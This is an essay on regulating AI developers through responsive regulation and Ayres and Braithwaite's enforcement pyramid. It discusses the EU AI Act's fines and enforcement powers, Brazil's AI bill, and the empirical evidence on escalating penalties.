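Under regulatory markets, the government would need to know less about how AI works and more about its results than under the proposal in *Nudging Robots*. That is sensible where results are frequent and easy to count, as with fraud or discrimination in hiring, but it works badly for rare disasters. Suppose two private regulators have five clients each, and each client causes a disaster on average once in 20 years under the lax regulator and once in 100 years under the strict one. After two years, the chance that no client has caused a disaster is about 60% for the lax regulator and 90% for the strict one. The government would often be unable to tell the two apart by results, and would need people who understand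 the technology well enough to examine the regulators' methods.

Capture can recur too, because private regulators depend on fees from the developers they regulate, and developers have reason to prefer a lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Hadfield and Clark propose that governments make rules to protect the integrity of private regulators. They do not expect the model to work in all circumstances, and it depends on a government that is willing to revoke a regulator's license.

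It also depends on a law requiring developers to buy oversight, whereas a government can set expectations immediately. An administration that prefers working with companies to regulating them is unlikely to seek such a law soon. It could still adopt part of the idea by publishing minimum qualifications for the auditors that companies hire under the Accord and asking to see the auditors' findings.

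## Ranking risks and escalating penalties

Regulators who have spent time with the industry still have to decide what to regulate first. Guihot and colleagues recommend ranking by risk, but this is hard to do, partly because a regulator has to place existential risk somewhere in the ranking.

A classification that appeared in the same year as "Nudging Robots" illustrates the difficulty. In *Law and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Robots*, Petit (2017) proposes matching the legal response to the kind of externality an AI application creates, where an externality is an effect on people other than those who make or buy a product. Petit distinguishes discrete, systemic and existential externalities. On a natural reading, a robot that injures a passer-by does discrete harm, trading programs that crash a stock market do systemic harm, and existential harm threatens humanity's survival.

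Comparing very different harms requires estimates that may be very poor. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants a year at a cost of €5,000 each, or €5 million in total. Another system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a €100 billion disaster, which is an expected harm of €10 million a year. A regulator who ranks by expected harm would address the second system first. But if the true chance is 1 in 100,000, its expected harm is only €1 million a year, and the hiring program comes first. Nobody can measure chances that small with much confidence, and for existential risk there are no past cases to count.

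The EU's AI Act mostly avoids this arithmetic by sorting systems according to their use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Chatbots must disclose that they are machines, and most other uses carry few duties. General-purpose models have separate rules, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. That threshold is easy to apply, but the amount of computing used to train a model is only an indirect measure of its danger. The Act has no tier for existential risk. The closest category is systemic risk, which can include problems in keeping a model under human control, according to the Act's preamble.

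### The enforcement pyramid

A ranking tells a regulator where to look but not what to do about a firm that breaks the rules. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, illustrate their enforcement pyramid with six rungs:

1. The regulator explains the rule and tries to persuade the firm to comply.
2. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter.
3. The firm has to pay a civil penalty.
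4. The regulator brings a criminal prosecution.
5. The regulator shuts the plant or suspends the firm's license for a time.
6. The firm loses its license for good.

The pyramid narrows toward the top because the regulator should use the severe measures least often. The levels can differ by industry. Ayres and Braithwaite drew a second pyramid for regulating whole industries, which begins with self-regulation. If that fails, firms write their own rules, but the government approves and enforces them. The next level is ordinary government rules with punishment at the regulator's discretion, and the top level is rules with automatic punishment.

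On this theory, persuasion works better when a firm believes that the regulator can and will escalate. A single severe penalty isn't enough. A regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air can hardly ever use it, because the public would find that excessive for all but the worst offenses, and the station's managers know this. Intermediate penalties give the regulator a credible next step. They also make stalling unprofitable. If the penalty stays the same however long a firm argues, the firm may gain by arguing for months even when compliance is cheap.

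Ayres and Braithwaite support the idea with a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, which identified a group that had enormous powers but almost never used them. The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over banks but relied on persuasion. The study shows that a powerful agency can be gentle, but not that its power makes the gentleness effective, because the data could not be used to measure how well the agencies achieved their goals. A tougher measure at the top is also not always better. In *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014), Braithwaite argues that the theory he co-founded fails in some important contexts where the measure at the top is violent.

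When a firm complies, the regulator returns to persuasion, since a firm that expects punishment either way has little reason to change. Ayres and Braithwaite describe Australian nursing home inspections as a series of episodes. Inspectors negotiate a plan with the home, check over the next month or two that the home is carrying it out, and then leave for a year or two. The next inspection starts afresh, although the inspectors may remember who cheated last time. Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, adds that firms are more likely to accept punishment as legitimate if the regulator tried dialogue first. Returning to persuasion can still be awkward, because a manager whose company the regulator has just prosecuted may not want a frank conversation.

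### A dangerous model and a harmless app

Two hypothetical companies illustrate the difference between risk-based and responsive regulation. One develops a model that can break into other organizations' computer networks. This company opens its logs to the regulator and fixes problems within days. The other sells an app that identifies houseplants from photographs. That company has not filed a required form and ignores the regulator's letters.

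| Approach | Cooperative developer, dangerous model | Defiant company, harmless app |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based | Inspect early and often, and require tests before release | Spend little or no time on it |
| Responsive | Use persuasion for as long as the developer cooperates | Warn the company, then fine it, then go further |
| Combined | Inspect often and require tests, but respond mildly to small breaches that the developer reports and fixes | Inspect rarely, but escalate the penalty for the missing form within a low limit |

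Each approach goes wrong in one of these cases if a regulator applies it mechanically. In *Really Responsive Regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) relay the legal scholar Karen Yeung's objection that a responsive regulator may go easy on a cooperative firm that has caused widespread harm and severely punish a stubborn one for something trivial. The objection is strong, but Ayres and Braithwaite do give seriousness some weight, since they want penalties to stay within what the community thinks fits the offense.

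Baldwin and Black point out that risk-based regulation tends to concentrate on familiar risks and neglect small ones, even though many small risks can add up to a large danger. One plant app is harmless, but 10,000 careless apps that collect people's photographs may not be. Random inspections partly address this problem, because no company can then be sure that the regulator will ignore it.

In practice the approaches overlap more than the table suggests. The British risk-based systems that Baldwin and Black describe score firms on both how likely they are to break the rules and how much damage a breach would do, so a firm's record can affect its score. A regulator who combines the two approaches should set a minimum and a maximum penalty for each breach based on the seriousness of the harm, so that the cooperative developer could not escape a penalty for serious damage.

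### When a fine is too small

How severe the upper rungs need to be depends partly on what a firm gains by breaking the rule. In a hypothetical case, a developer can save €10 million by skipping a safety test, and the regulator has a 25% chance of finding out. The developer's expected fine is a quarter of the actual fine, so it exceeds the saving only if the actual fine is more than €40 million.

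For providers of general-purpose models, the AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This developer therefore faces a fine of at most €30 million, and its expected fine is no more than €7.5 million. If it cares only about money, it skips the test and comes out €2.5 million ahead on average.

Better detection would help, because at the maximum fine, running the test becomes cheaper than skipping it once the chance of detection rises above one in three. The regulator could also require any developer it catches to run the missing test. The developer would then lose its €10 million saving as well as paying the fine, and with a €30 million fine, its expected gain from skipping the test would equal its expected loss. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a developer that expects a lower fine would still skip the test.

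The regulator can close the gap by escalating further and also restricting sales of the untested model. If the restriction costs the developer more than €10 million in profit, the total penalty exceeds €40 million and skipping the test is no longer profitable. The restriction could be fairly short for a model that earns millions a week.

Regulators seldom know the detection rate that this calculation needs. Baldwin and Black recount that Britain's National Audit Office could not determine how many breaches of fishing rules went undetected, partly because the system relied on fishers to report their own catches. The AI Office has a similar problem when it must rely on developers to report incidents.

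Not all managers calculate like this. In interviews that Ayres and Braithwaite draw on, Braithwaite found that many executives cared about their reputation and about obeying the law even when breaking it would have been profitable. The calculation matters most for companies that have considered the rule and decided to ignore it.

### The European Union's new powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce risks, restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market, and impose fines. Many of these powers would fit on an enforcement pyramid. The Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before demanding information or ordering a measure. If the provider promises to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can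 make that promise binding and close the matter.

In the case of the invented developer, the AI Office could start by asking for the test and accepting a binding promise to run it. If the developer broke the promise, the Commission could fine it, then restrict the model until the test was done. The Act does not oblige the Commission to take these steps in order, so the Commission can act at once against a serious danger. When it sets a fine, it must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider has made. The Act thus combines the two approaches by setting tiers based on risk and leaving some room to respond to conduct.

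The Commission may find it hard to use its strongest measure, withdrawing a model from the market. If thousands of European businesses rely on the model, withdrawal would hurt them too, much as closing a television station punishes its viewers. Lesser restrictions are therefore especially important. For example, the Commission might let existing customers keep a model but stop the provider from signing up new ones until the model passes a test. Restricting sales would do little, though, to reduce the danger from a model that a company uses only internally.

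### Brazil's bill moves away from the theory

Legislators can also remove responsive elements from a law as they revise it. In *Atuação parlamentar e a Teoria da Regulação Responsiva na Regulação da IA*, Dalmoro (2025) looked for such removals in Brazil's Bill 2338/2023, a general law on AI, by comparing four versions: the bill as Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it, Senator Eduardo Gomes's first report of June 2024, the final report that a temporary committee on AI approved, and the text the full Senate passed on 10 December 2024.

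Dalmoro used IraMuteQ, a program that counts words and maps which ones occur together. Dalmoro removed words that any such bill would contain, such as "artificial intelligence" and "amendment", then selected terms that might indicate a responsive approach and compared their use and connections across the four versions. Dalmoro had expected the senators' changes to move the final text away from the principles of responsive regulation, and concluded that they had.

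This is useful evidence about the bill's language but weaker evidence about how Brazil would enforce it. A law can give a regulator a full range of penalties without using the theory's vocabulary, or use words like "cooperation" throughout and still give the regulator no way to punish a firm that refuses to cooperate. The choice of terms also involved judgment. Comparing the powers and penalties in each version clause by clause would be a good check on the result. After the Senate's vote, the bill still had to go through the Chamber of Deputies.

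### Does responsive regulation work?

The theory is much better known than it is tested. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) describes a review that narrowed more than 1,000 journal articles citing the 1992 book to 30. The reviewer concluded in Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) that it remains unknown whether responsive regulation outperforms the alternatives or when it works best.

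*Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (Nielsen and Parker, 2009), one of the most direct tests of the theory, used a survey to study how businesses perceived the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission's reactions to them during investigations and enforcement. The Commission enforces competition and consumer law. Between mid-2004 and mid-2005, 999 large businesses answered the questionnaire, though only those that had dealt with an investigation could describe one from experience.

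Nielsen and Parker tested two versions of the theory. In the "tit for tat" version, the regulator becomes tougher or milder as the firm's conduct changes. The "restorative justice" version puts more weight on treating the firm with respect and letting it repair the harm. They found little evidence that regulators used tit for tat. Where regulators did use it, there was a small amount of evidence that it changed firms' behavior as predicted, but not their attitudes. The restorative version had clearer effects on attitudes, but not on behavior.

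These results are a problem for the simple form of the theory, which predicts that the regulator's reactions will improve both. But they do not show that escalation fails, because regulators rarely escalate, and so a survey can provide little evidence of its effects.

A second analysis of the survey, Parker and Nielsen's *The Fels Effect* (2011), is more encouraging. It divided the businesses into those that saw the ACCC as threatening, as unthreatening, or as both strong and fair. Fear alone had some influence on how businesses managed compliance. Seeing the regulator as strong and fair went with better compliance management and better attitudes, but only a minority of businesses saw it that way. Good compliance management could partly explain the favorable view, since a company with a good compliance department has less to fear from the ACCC and may find it fairer. Parker and Nielsen also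 thought a company's resources and management style probably mattered more than its opinion of the regulator.

Van Duin, Dekker and colleagues (2018) examined whether responsive regulation improves the quality of the information that firms report to authorities. They found no support for the average effect they had expected, but some support for the effect depending on the time horizon. That fits tit for tat, in which a firm cooperates now because it expects to meet the same regulator again. A start-up that expects to run out of money or be sold within a year has less reason to cooperate.

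Braithwaite is more confident, and his page on the theory, *Responsive regulation*, lists several publications as evidence that it is effective, including a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime. Together, the studies give reasonable support for being firm and fair, but much less for the claim that climbing a pyramid step by step works better than other ways of enforcing the law.

### Objections and Braithwaite's replies

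Starting with persuasion is dangerous if the first violation can cause a catastrophe. Baldwin and Black argue that a regulator may need to go straight to severe penalties in such cases. An AI developer that released the weights of an untested model, for example, could not take them back, and a later fine would not help anyone the model had harmed.

Braithwaite treats starting low as a presumption that allows exceptions. In later work that Baldwin and Black discuss, Braithwaite still wanted regulators to negotiate first, but to choose the next step according to the type of firm. They should deter calculating firms and take away incompetent or irrational firms' ability to do harm, for instance by revoking their licenses. This helps only if the regulator can tell which kind of firm it is facing before the damage occurs. For irreversible risks, it is better to require a test before release, as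 medicines regulators do. The first violation is then a missing test, and the regulator can block the release while it negotiates.

Firms may also misread a regulator's signals or receive conflicting ones. In 2005 Baldwin and Black studied enforcement at Britain's environment department. The State Veterinary Service, the Rural Payments Agency and local authorities each had some responsibility for cattle identification, for example. A farmer who got a friendly visit from one body and a threat from another might not know which to believe. AI companies in Europe can face the AI Office, national authorities and data protection regulators over the same product. *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (2009) identifies further assumptions behind the theory, including that inspectors can tell which enforcement style suits a firm and can control the unintended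 effects of their conduct.

The reply is that regulators should explain their disapproval fully and listen to the firm. Braithwaite considers listening more fundamental than the pyramid. This should reduce misunderstandings between a firm and a single regulator, but it will not settle disagreements between regulators, who would have to agree on which of them speaks to the firm about a given problem.

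The most practical difficulty is that harsher penalties may be unavailable. Legislators may not have provided them, courts may impose tiny fines, or officials may lack the money or political support to use the powers they have. Baldwin and Black therefore want regulators to respond to their own institutions and results as well as to the firm's behavior, and to change methods that are not working.

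Braithwaite proposes "networked escalation", an idea that grew out of work on developing countries whose governments struggle to control powerful corporations. A regulator that cannot climb the pyramid alone brings in other organizations with influence over the firm. For AI, these could include insurers that refuse to cover an untested model, business customers that stop buying it, and regulators in larger markets. Cloud companies could cut off computing power, but several have invested billions in the developers they would have to discipline. Insurers and customers have much less reason to act when a model harms strangers than when it threatens them with losses.
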